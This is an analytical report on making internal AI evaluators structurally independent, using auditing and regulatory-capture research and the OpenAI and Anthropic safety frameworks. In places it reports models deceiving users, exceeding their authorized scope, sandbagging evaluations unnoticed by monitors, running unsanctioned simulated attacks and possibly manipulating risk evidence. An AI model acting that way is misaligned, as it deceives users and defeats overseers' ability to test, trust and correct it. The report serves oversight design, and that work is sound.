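# Designing structurally independent evaluators for AI systems inside deploying organizations

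## What an internal evaluator is and what makes it independent

An internal evaluator is a person or team inside an organization that tests an AI system, or the controls around it, and reports whether it meets a safety standard. Companies that build AI models and government agencies that use them rely on these evaluators when deciding whether a system is safe enough to deploy. The weakness of this arrangement is that the organization pays the evaluator, whose findings may disrupt its plans. Auditors have worked on the same problem for decades, and most of the evidence on how to deal with it comes from them.

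OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows the arrangement at work. The company confirmed the decision on September 28, 2026, having planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. The findings came from OpenAI's own tests. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than the previous one on two of them, which covered staying within authorized scope and reporting the actions it had taken.

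Everyone who took part in that decision, as far as the company has described it, works for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the published procedure for the gravest risks. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and makes the final decision on each launch the framework covers. The leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). Deception is not one of them, so the Astra decision may have followed another process inside the company. Still, the framework shows who answers to whom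 at OpenAI, which described it in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

In September the decision matched the test results, but the framework's rules don't require it to. Independence matters most when a chief executive sees bad scores and still wants to launch. Under the rules, the chief executive could order the launch, and only the board could reverse the order.

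### Terms

In the Astra case, Jain's staff are the evaluator. The deployer is the part of the organization that wants to release or use the system and is accountable for its success. In a lab, the deployer includes research leadership as well as product managers, because the people who trained a model also have a stake in its release. In a government agency, it is usually the office that runs the program the system will serve.

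The two are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Jain told reporters safety work involves a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. Laziness is mainly a commercial problem, so the evaluator was already weighing the deployer's concerns when it decided what counts as a pass. That decision determines much of the result before testing begins.

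Structural independence is protection that comes from rules on appointment, money, reporting and access, not from the evaluator's character. A stubborn and honest tester may report bad news under any rules, but an organization cannot count on always having one.

The most exact account of such rules comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress and writes the standards that federal auditors follow. Under those standards an audit office can sit inside the body it audits and still count as structurally independent, provided the law protects it. GAO's *Inspectors General* (2020) gives these protections:

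- If the head of the audit office loses the post, the agency must report this to the legislature, with the reasons.
- The audit office reports regularly to a legislature or another independent governing body.
- The audited body cannot interfere with the start, scope, timing or completion of an audit.
- It cannot interfere with the findings either, or with how and when the audit office reports them.
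- The audit office alone chooses, promotes and dismisses its staff.

A company's board is its closest equivalent to a legislature. By the standards in this list, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has little structural independence. The chief executive appoints its members and receives their recommendations. Under the framework, the board's committee requires any reports it wants from the company's leadership rather than from the group. However, OpenAI set the group up to advise and never called it an auditor.

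Self-review means judging work that one helped to produce, or decisions that one helped to make. Under GAO's standards, no safeguard is enough in the clearest cases, such as when the same individual prepares and audits a financial statement, or when auditors take on management's job by deciding which recommendations the agency will carry out. Self-review arises easily in AI work. The researcher who best understands how a model deceives is often the right person to help fix it, but should not then certify the fix. A whole company can be in this position. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the base model of the cancelled release while it worked on the failings, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the next release, appeared on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. Outside testers can help with such a repair, but under OpenAI's procedures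 the company decides when the repair is good enough.

An evaluator is captured when it serves the interests of those it checks, whether through pressure, reward or habit. It may still sincerely believe it is rigorous. Two of the threats that GAO asks auditors to watch for lead directly to capture. One is undue influence, as when an inspector fears dismissal because management dislikes a draft report. The other is familiarity, a close or long relationship with the people under audit, which can capture an evaluator without any threat or bribe.

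Finally, legal independence, which is what the written rules promise, differs from actual independence, which is how freely the evaluator acts in practice. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he complained about the culture rather than a missing rule, saying that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its practices. This is one former employee's view, but it describes a problem that the written rules would not reveal, because a company can follow every step of its procedure and still give the evaluator two days for work that needs two weeks.

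GAO also distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. An evaluator lacks independence in appearance if a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude that something had compromised its judgment, even if nothing had. In a 2018 GAO survey, most permanent inspectors general did not think acting (temporary) ones were inherently less independent of mind, but most did think they were less independent in appearance. Appearance matters a good deal in AI evaluation because the public usually cannot rerun the tests.

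### Three institutions with a longer record

AI evaluation teams are young, and there are few of them to study. Three older institutions face much the same problem.

Inspectors general (IGs) are officials whom US law places inside federal agencies to audit and investigate them. Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) traces the office to the late 1950s. Congress created an "IG and Comptroller" for the State Department in 1959, and the Department of Agriculture got an inspector general in 1962. The model for the Inspector General Act of 1978 came in 1976, after congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare and weaknesses in its audit and investigative units. A House committee proposed putting all those units under one official who would report directly to the department's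 secretary and run no programs. The 1978 act extended the idea to 12 agencies, and 70 such inspectors exist today. The Senate committee behind the act wanted to remove what it called the "inherent conflict of interest" of auditors working under the people whose programs they audited. An IG therefore reports to both the agency head and Congress. Twice a year the IG writes a report, which the agency head must pass to Congress within 30 days. The agency head may add comments but cannot change the text. The agency head also cannot stop an IG from opening or finishing an investigation, with some exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

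A supreme audit institution is a country's national audit office, which audits the government from outside the ministries. GAO is the American one. It is further removed from the ministries than an inspector general, though the government can still influence it. In interviews for the OECD study *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions*, people who work with these offices raised concerns that the executive, the main body under audit, helps set the audit office's budget and shape its work program. In many countries the executive also has a formal role in choosing the office's head. The study found that informal norms and the behavior of other institutions can matter as much as the constitution or the statute. It also found that ministries that neglect their own accounting and controls may come to expect the audit office to make up for this, and the office then risks auditing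 the results of its own influence.

Internal audit is a function inside an organization that tests its risk management and reports to the board, usually through the board's audit committee. It is independent of senior management on the organization chart, though its staff are all employees. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed that each company building the most capable general-purpose models should have one. He warns that people in AI often use "internal audit" for any check a company runs on itself, whereas in corporate governance the term means only this function, which has a fixed purpose and place in the organization. He also concedes that senior management can capture it, that it slows things down, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can spot bad practice.

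### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, maintains the three lines model, which defines internal audit's place in an organization. The model divides responsibility for risk among three groups of staff so that their work doesn't overlap or leave gaps.

Suppose a lab is about to release an agent that writes and runs code on customers' computers. The researchers and engineers who build it are the first line. They own the risk, meaning they decide what the agent may access and they fix what goes wrong. A risk team forms the second line, which gives the builders expertise and also challenges them. It might set the score at which the agent counts as dangerous at hacking, review the tests, and object to a launch. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of the other two, and it builds nothing and sets no thresholds itself. It checks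 whether the risk team fixed the threshold before seeing the score, whether the testers had the same version that customers will get, and whether a warning from one month reached the person who signed the release the next. It then reports its findings to the board.

A team like Jain's fits best in the second line, and so does OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The part of OpenAI's framework that assigns decision-making roles lists the group, the leadership and the board, but no internal audit function. It is hard for an evaluator to be independent in the second line. Its members are supposed to both help the builders and judge them, so they may end up reviewing their own work, and they normally answer to management.

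Schuett notes that the three lines of defense model has critics, but that most listed companies use it and it is especially popular in finance. Its main difficulty in a lab is probably that it relies on the lines being distinct. If one researcher helps train an AI model, designs its safety tests and drafts the report on them, the organization chart may show three lines that aren't separate in practice.

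### Testing a model and auditing an organization

In the example, "evaluation" covers two different jobs. One is to test the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the predecessor of the cancelled model, describes the company's own tests, including whether the model respects warnings, whether it declines to exploit a planted trap while working on hard hacking problems, and whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken. The card also covers outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a private safety lab.

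The other job is to audit the organization's controls, the procedures that are supposed to turn test results into sound decisions. For example, OpenAI promises in its framework to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and to let employees request a summary of the test results, within limits for sensitive material. An auditor could check both promises without testing a model.

Success at testing models is little evidence of success at checking a company's controls, or vice versa. OpenAI's agents got into Australian government medical data in 2026, and the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks, a delay Jackson (2026) complained about in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. A model's deception score would not have exposed the slow disclosure process. A company with immaculate procedures can also approve a dangerous model because its tests were poor. The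 two jobs require different skills and probably attract different pressure, since a second team can repeat a software test, while a finding about controls is often about the evaluator's colleague or boss.

### Closeness and dependence

An internal evaluator sees more than an external one and can act sooner, but it depends more on the people it checks. The Congressional Research Service says that placing inspectors general inside agencies builds the expertise needed for in-depth reviews. Schuett ranks outside auditors and supervisory authorities as more independent than any internal audit function.

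The Astra models show how internal and external evaluation can differ in timing. OpenAI's own staff caught the faults of GPT-6.1 before the launch. The UK institute published its report on the previous model, GPT-6, on the same day, September 28, when GPT-6 was already available to customers. The report found that in simulations GPT-6 carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The institute already knew the model, having contributed to its system card, but only OpenAI could call off a launch based on its own tests.

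Jackson thought the cancellation was the right decision but objected that a private company had made it. He argued that whoever has the best model on the market earns the most, and that a rival may not show the same restraint. The cancellation is good evidence that in-house testers can sometimes stop a product, since it came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, when users were promising to switch to a competitor. It is weaker evidence that they can do so reliably. OpenAI had just had a series of incidents with its agents, and Jackson saw signs that safety news was scaring investors, so caution may also have suited the company that week. Outsiders also hear about launches that evaluators stop far more often than about findings that evaluators soften.

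An inspector general works inside the agency it audits and can report to Congress without the agency head being able to block it. This arrangement is meant to keep the auditor close to the agency without making it dependent on the agency head. It only partly succeeds, because agency heads appoint 30 of the 70 inspectors general, mostly at smaller bodies.

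## Why evaluators come to favor those they check

Economists study this problem with a model of three parties. A principal wants the truth about an agent but lacks the time or expertise to find it, and so employs a supervisor. The supervisor and the agent can then agree to keep the principal in the dark. Jean Tirole set out the idea in 1986, and Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied it to public regulation in a working paper that became a journal article in 1991. Their principal is Congress, their supervisor is a regulatory agency, and their agent is a monopoly. In an AI lab, the principal is the board, the supervisor is the evaluator, and the agent is the deployer. ("Agent" in this sense has nothing to do with AI agents.)

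### The collusion model

The monopoly knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run, but Congress doesn't. A low-cost firm can therefore pose as a high-cost one, make less effort, and keep the surplus. The agency investigates and sometimes learns the truth. If it finds evidence, it can show Congress or claim that the search failed, but it cannot forge evidence. It can therefore do harm only by hiding what it finds. A low-cost firm will pay the agency to do this, because it would lose the surplus if Congress saw the evidence.

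An evaluator who catches a model deceiving its users is in a similar position. The board has not seen the test logs, so the evaluator can either report the result or call the tests inconclusive.

Laffont and Tirole think firms seldom pay regulators in cash. More common favors are the hope of a later job, personal friendship, and an industry's willingness to hold back public criticism of the agency. In a lab, the favor could be a promotion, a place on a prestigious project, or an easier working life. Favors usually cost the giver more than they are worth to the recipient, because an official would rather have the money spent on a dinner than the dinner itself, and may also fear prosecution or dislike betraying the public. In their model, a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ), so the agency receives a share k = 1/(1 + λ) of what the firm spends.

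Congress could pay the agency a flat salary if collusion were impossible, because the agency would have no reason to lie. But when the firm and the agency can collude, even a small favor makes silence the better choice for the agency. Congress then has to pay the agency more when it exposes the firm, and the extra pay must at least match what the firm can offer.

With a penalty for hiding evidence added, silence pays when

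kΔ > s + pF

Here Δ is what the deployer loses from a bad report, and k is the share of that loss that can reach the evaluator as favors. On the other side, s is the evaluator's reward for reporting, p is the chance that someone discovers the silence, and F is the penalty. Laffont and Tirole have no separate penalty term and count the risk of legal sanctions as part of λ. A separate term makes the effect of inspections and sanctions easier to see, as long as k excludes that risk.

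### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a bad report would cost the deployer $10 million and that 5% of this, or $500,000, could reach the evaluator as favors for staying silent. Suppose also that reporting earns the evaluator $100,000, and that an evaluator caught hiding a result loses $2 million in pay and future earnings. If p is the probability that a hidden result is uncovered, honesty is at least as good for the evaluator as silence when 0.1 + 2p ≥ 0.5 (in millions of dollars), so p must be at least 0.2, or one hidden result in five.

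Each safeguard changes a particular term, and the table shows how much that change lowers the detection rate the principal needs.

| Change | A safeguard that could produce it | Lowest p that deters silence |
|---|---|---|
| No change | | 20% |
| Δ falls from 10 to 5 | Staff bonuses that don't depend on the launch date | 7.5% |
| k falls from 0.05 to 0.025 | The deployer has no say in the evaluator's pay or promotion | 7.5% |
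| s rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | The board rewards well-founded bad news | 15% |
| F rises from 2 to 4 | Heavier sanctions for hiding a result | 10% |

Other safeguards raise p itself. The most direct is a back-check, which independently retests a sample of the evaluator's findings. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, changed several of these terms at once.

In this example, deterrence fails if a bad report would cost the deployer more than $42 million. The evaluator would then gain by staying silent even if discovery were certain, because 5% of the loss would exceed the reward and the full penalty combined. Delaying a leading lab's main model could plausibly cost more than that. But k would probably shrink as the stakes grew, since a company can pass only a limited amount to a salaried tester without anyone noticing. Most of Laffont and Tirole's results still hold when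 the largest possible favor depends on the stake but isn't proportional to it.

The paper's main remedy is to reduce Δ. Congress gives the firm a contract closer to plain reimbursement of its costs, which leaves the firm less surplus to protect but also less reason to become efficient. Similarly, a lab that stopped rewarding its product managers for shipping on time would reduce the pressure on its testers but launch products more slowly.

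Sharing the results among several evaluators should also help, though this goes beyond the original model. If five evaluators each hold the evidence and any of them can report it, the deployer has to satisfy all five. Split five ways, the $500,000 in the example is $100,000 each, which is no more than the reward for reporting.

Threats work in the opposite direction from rewards, so in the formula a threat lowers s. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the theory and evidence, covers coercive pressure as well as favors. If a bad report also cost the evaluator $300,000 in lost prospects, s would fall to minus $200,000, and the required detection rate would rise from 20% to 35%.

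### Collusion that leaves little trace

The basic model assumes that the supervisor has already found something. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds an earlier deal, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. It finds that the principal can ignore this danger when supervision is cheap and likely to produce information, but some AI tests are expensive and unlikely to produce any. An evaluator that never runs an expensive test for sabotage has no bad result to hide. A back-check of its findings would show nothing wrong, so a reviewer would have to ask which tests are missing.

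The parties may not need an explicit deal either. In De Chiara and Schwarz's *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, a firm may prefer to offer regulators well-paid jobs later rather than bribe them in secret, because everyone can see the jobs. Each hire shows the regulators still in office that the firm rewards regulators who favor it, and the practice can become an industry norm without anyone discussing it. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who thought that military officers managing contracts might damage their chance of a second career if they controlled a contractor too strictly.

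Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, judge the evidence for this "revolving door" weak and note that only a small fraction of regulators' staff seek or get jobs in the industry they regulate. That is less reassuring for an internal evaluator, who already works for the same company as the deployer and can benefit from the deployer's goodwill without changing jobs.

Laffont and Tirole found that rival pressures on a supervisor don't cancel out. Because the supervisor's discretion consists in hiding information, a group that wants information hidden has more influence over the supervisor than a group that wants it revealed. By the same reasoning, a deployer that wants silence would have more influence over an evaluator than customers who push equally hard for honesty. Even groups with opposite aims can both want information hidden. In one version of the model, the firm wants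 Congress uninformed so that it can keep its surplus, and environmentalists want the same because it leads to lower output and less pollution.

### Capture without a bargain

The evaluators discussed so far knowingly hide the truth, but Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) think most professionals are not this dishonest. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, they examine American accounting firms, whose clients hire them and pay their fees, after scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. They argue that pressure to slant a conclusion builds up gradually and that most professionals never notice it, a process they call "moral seduction". An auditor's sincere belief in their own independence is therefore poor evidence that they are independent.

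The experimental evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five invented cases in which the accounting rules offered no clear answer. Half were told that the company in the case had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second 21%. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The auditors working for the company also valued the disputed items more generously, but not to a statistically significant degree.

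The effect may well be larger in real audits, because nobody in the experiment stood to lose a client and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The participants had also just come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had shut down after a criminal conviction, so they had good reason to be strict. Some worked out the right accounting themselves before judging the company's version, and others did so afterward. The order made no detectable difference, so an AI evaluator probably can't escape the bias just by forming a view before reading the deployer's.

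In another experiment, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested whether people could set the bias aside. Participants played the buyer and seller of a fictional company, each with an adviser. The advisers gave a public valuation and then a private one that only the experimenters would see, with a $3 payment for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure. The bias persisted in the private valuations, which suggests that the advisers believed their public ones.

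Three dollars is a weak test of money's influence, but the result still exposes a gap in the collusion model. An evaluator who doesn't know that a judgment is slanted isn't weighing a favor against a penalty, so raising the penalty F will do little. A back-check can still correct the error, even if it no longer deters it. Keeping the evaluator at a distance from the deployer should work better than threats because it removes the source of the bias.

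The same psychology probably affects self-review. Moore and colleagues draw on research showing that people who have argued for one side recall those arguments more easily when they later try to be neutral, and that people adjust their beliefs to fit positions they have already taken. After a month of persuading colleagues that a safety fix will work, a researcher can think of reasons to pass it much more easily than reasons to fail it.

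A shared outlook is harder to separate from ordinary expertise. Agrell and Gautier report that sympathy for regulated companies is common among junior and mid-level staff at regulators, even though few of them move to the industry. Evaluators and deployers in a lab often have the same training and read the same research, and may come to regard the same faults as normal. Yet good relations also help an auditor learn things, and an independent evaluator whom nobody will talk to is not very useful. Schuett cites a study that lists the quality of client relationships among the factors behind good audits of computer systems.

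In technical fields, evaluators may most often come to favor deployers because they depend on them for information. Agrell and Gautier call this "soft capture". A government pays a regulator to report on a company. The regulator can investigate at its own expense or pass on the company's figures, which are free but less accurate, and the government can't tell which it has received. Passing on the figures saves the regulator effort and lets the company keep more of its surplus. Because this involves no exchange of favors, a ban on gifts or job offers would have no effect on it.

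The examples come from overstretched agencies. Between 1971 and 2004, the US workforce covered by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration grew from 58 million to 115 million, while the agency's staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100. The agency came to rely on standards and estimates from industry. Industry consultants estimated that complying with a 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, a toxic chemical used in plastics, would cost $1 billion, but companies spent less than $280 million. In Sweden, the energy regulator endorsed a service standard written by the electricity companies' association. Parliament later pressed for an independent standard, but the regulator's proposal still drew on the structure and amounts in the industry's version.

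An AI evaluator with little time or computing power can end up in the same position by reusing the deployer's test scripts or accepting the deployer's account of how it trained the model. To remedy this, the principal has to pay for an independent investigation and give the evaluator a reason to carry it out. Agrell and Gautier concede that a principal may prefer to tolerate soft capture. They also mention research on "situational capture", in which finding more violations creates more work for the inspector. Likewise, a tester who reports a new kind of deception may spend the next month documenting it.

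### Where the theory stops

Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein made the strongest claim about auditors in 1997, before most of these experiments. Their MIT Sloan Management Review article, *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, argued that auditors could not stay objective while the companies they audited hired, paid and fired them. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* tested this claim and found that self-serving bias disappeared when the people playing auditors belonged to groups that created social pressure to conform to group goals.

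This is a laboratory game, but it suggests that a profession with strict norms can protect its members' judgment. The group an evaluator identifies with probably matters, since identifying with other testers may give some protection, while identifying mainly with the company's mission could increase bias. AI evaluators don't yet have much of a profession to belong to.

Researchers disagree about how much evidence should come before reform. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) responded to Nelson, a critic who wanted to trust the profession and collect more data first, by arguing that doing nothing was the greater risk. Moss and Carpenter think there is no longer compelling evidence for the older view that powerful companies inevitably capture their regulators. They treat capture as a matter of degree, which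 makes prevention worth studying.

Moral motives fit fairly easily into the collusion model. Laffont and Tirole count an official's concern for public service among the things that make favors inefficient, so a conscientious evaluator has a lower k. In the worked example, an evaluator who would give up $400,000 to avoid hiding a dangerous result needs no monitoring. But it is hard for the principal to know in advance which evaluators have such motives.

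Reputation can also encourage honesty. If other employers want testers known for finding serious faults, a tough report raises s. But rewards for toughness can encourage false alarms. These can't occur in the model, which assumes that the supervisor can't invent evidence, but an AI evaluator often has to judge whether bad behavior in a simulation would occur in real use. Laffont and Tirole also point out that a supervisor with a reputation for accepting a loss in order to hurt others could threaten to suppress the truth, and so demand favors from people who need it to come out.

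Laffont and Tirole assume that the principal, Congress, wants to know the truth and acts in the public interest. They admit this is an oversimplification, and of their assumptions it fits AI labs worst. At OpenAI, the chief executive who decides on launches also answers for the company's commercial success. If the person who sets the evaluator's rewards would rather not hear bad news, only the board or someone outside the company has a reason to reward honest reporting.

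## How frontier AI developers organize evaluation

Anthropic and OpenAI have published their rules for judging whether a model is safe enough to use. At each company, employees write the risk assessment and the chief executive takes part in the final decision. The companies differ in who else must agree and who can see the results. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have also published frameworks, and their arrangements may differ.

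Such documents began as voluntary promises. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, they later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the Californian and European rules. Anthropic still calls its main policy voluntary and addresses further legal duties in separate documents.

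### How Anthropic reaches a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival. Under the policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on every publicly available model and some that only employees use. In it, Anthropic gives the test results, the precautions in place and the remaining risk, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

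Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft a report. Other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They send their decision, the report and the employees' comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that chooses some of the company's directors.

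So the board usually hears about a decision after the two executives have made it. But it also receives the employees' criticisms, which makes it harder for managers to present a disputed assessment as settled. Anthropic also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to everyone with regular clearance. Until July, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to the full text, but the company narrowed access because some of the material is highly sensitive and its workforce is growing.

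In the collusion model, silence is harder to secure when more people hold the evidence, so 200 readers would be hard to keep quiet. But they can check only what the drafters wrote down. They wouldn't notice a worrying log that the drafters didn't quote, and they might not notice that a test was never run.

Anthropic requires extra approval when "marginal risk analysis", its term for arguing that a release adds little danger beyond what already exists, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. In those cases, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. For example, Anthropic could argue that releasing a model capable of helping a criminal break into a hospital's network adds little danger because a rival already sells one that does it equally well.

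The extra check is sensible, because the argument becomes easier to make each time a careless competitor releases something. An in-house evaluator would also struggle to test the argument, with little access to a rival's safeguards. But Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether the comparison played a "major" role. It is probably the chief executive and the officer, since they handle the report first.

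Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, but when it releases one that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. If a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research, Anthropic has 30 days after recognizing this to publish the analysis. Employees may therefore be using a model before outsiders can read about its dangers. The next Risk Report must revisit these deployment decisions and discuss whether they still seem reasonable. This review is useful, but the two people who approve the report are also responsible for deployment decisions.

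### One officer with several jobs

The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, oversees its implementation and approves development and deployment decisions. The officer also checks major contracts against the policy and makes sure the work has enough resources. Employees who think the company has broken the policy can report the suspected violation to the officer.

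If a tester believes that Anthropic skipped a required step before a launch, the complaint may go to the same officer who approved the launch and decides what the policy requires. This comes close to the self-review that GAO's standards warn against. The arrangement does have a practical advantage, since an officer with this much authority can correct a mistake the day someone reports it.

Anthropic also has reporting channels that bypass the officer. Employees can report anonymously, and they can go to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If a complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, a board member must receive it. The board gets a quarterly update on complaints, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic (2026) updated its reporting rules to add a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation. This is probably useful because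 a tester under deadline often won't know whether a shortcut breaks the rules.

These channels protect a complaint better than they protect the original decision. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer make that decision together, with no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. If both must approve, the officer has a veto, but it offers little protection if the chief executive can replace them. The officer is an employee, and Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy who appoints or dismisses the officer.

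Anthropic also promises to review its own implementation of the policy regularly and to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The outside review does not cover the substance of decisions. The reviewer could find that the board never received a Risk Report, but judging whether the report was wrong would be outside the review's scope.

### Standards that depend on judgment

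Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, in February 2026, separated the company's own plans, which apply regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Under those recommendations, developers should also present a strong argument that a model is safe, whereas earlier versions of the policy listed specific controls.

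An evaluator working to such a standard has to judge whether an argument is good enough, which is harder than comparing a score with a limit. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

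An in-house evaluator is most likely to favor the deployer when making subjective assessments, as the auditors in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment favored their supposed client.

Fixed rules also had faults. Anthropic once required a full round of tests every three months, and found that this pushed teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. In a review of the policy's first year, the company reported that one round had finished three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, but it both identified the lapses and judged their severity, concluding that they posed minimal risk.

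The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the standard, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some changes strengthened outside control. In April, for example, the trust gained the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

The July version revised the threshold for automated AI research. A steady or slowing pace of progress no longer counts as crossing it, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to mark the start of a runaway acceleration. That definition is reasonable, and the company published the change. But crossing the threshold is one of the conditions that make external review compulsory, so the people under review helped change when that review is required.

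### When models help to produce the evidence

AI systems increasingly do some of the checking. Anthropic plans to log all critical work on AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior by employees and models. It also warns that future models might carry out much of the research behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the results.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. It did so when OpenAI pushed it to evade them, and in ordinary tests it violated safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Rules about who appoints and pays the evaluator do not protect against evidence that a model has falsified. Someone also has to check a sample of the evidence by another method, and using a second model from the same company may not be enough because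 it may share the first one's faults.

Anthropic wants its internal red team, the employees who attack its safeguards to test them, to become better at finding ways past those safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. Those programs pay outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Because this target compares the team with outsiders, it doesn't depend on the team's opinion of its own work, and the team would have a hard time explaining away a shortfall.

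### OpenAI's path from test to launch

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework begins with automated tests that serve as proxies for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance the score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. This keeps a deployer from changing that score after seeing the result, although the final finding also depends on a "holistic" judgment of all the evidence.

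The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a team of internal safety leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or recommend deeper research, such as laboratory studies by outsiders. A model that reaches the level OpenAI calls High needs adequate safeguards before release. The group reads a second report on those safeguards and can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. The company's leadership makes the decision.

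The group does have the final say on one question, whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. Without this power, a product team might avoid review by presenting a new model as a minor update. But OpenAI also tells the group to strive for recommendations that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so the group must consider the deployer's convenience before the deployer objects.

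OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a highly capable model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions do not include board approval. A company could combine Anthropic's requirement that more people approve this kind of argument with OpenAI's tighter limits on what they may approve.

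Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the Frontier Governance Framework covers deception as part of "loss of control", the risk that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. Under this framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. It records why it considers a risk acceptable, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations. It may have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra through this process. But OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control levels exploratory, so the evaluators would have had little settled guidance on how much deception is too much.

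OpenAI added another check for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026, and which was its first model to reach the framework's top level, Critical, for cybersecurity. An alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, can now block a model even from internal use. OpenAI didn't state in its overview who runs the test or who could waive it, and the strength of the check depends largely on who holds those powers.

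### Safety staff inside the research division

In 2026, OpenAI changed who oversees the people who run its tests. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, chief research officer Mark Chen told employees that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis, becoming the third person to hold the post since 2024.

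Chen told WIRED that safety work should be integrated with model development and have an earlier, more direct role in decisions about new models. He has a point, since a tester who is present during training can get a problem fixed, but by a week before launch can do little except object. However, under the new arrangement an evaluator's reports pass through a manager responsible for both safety and research, and research leadership is part of the deployer.

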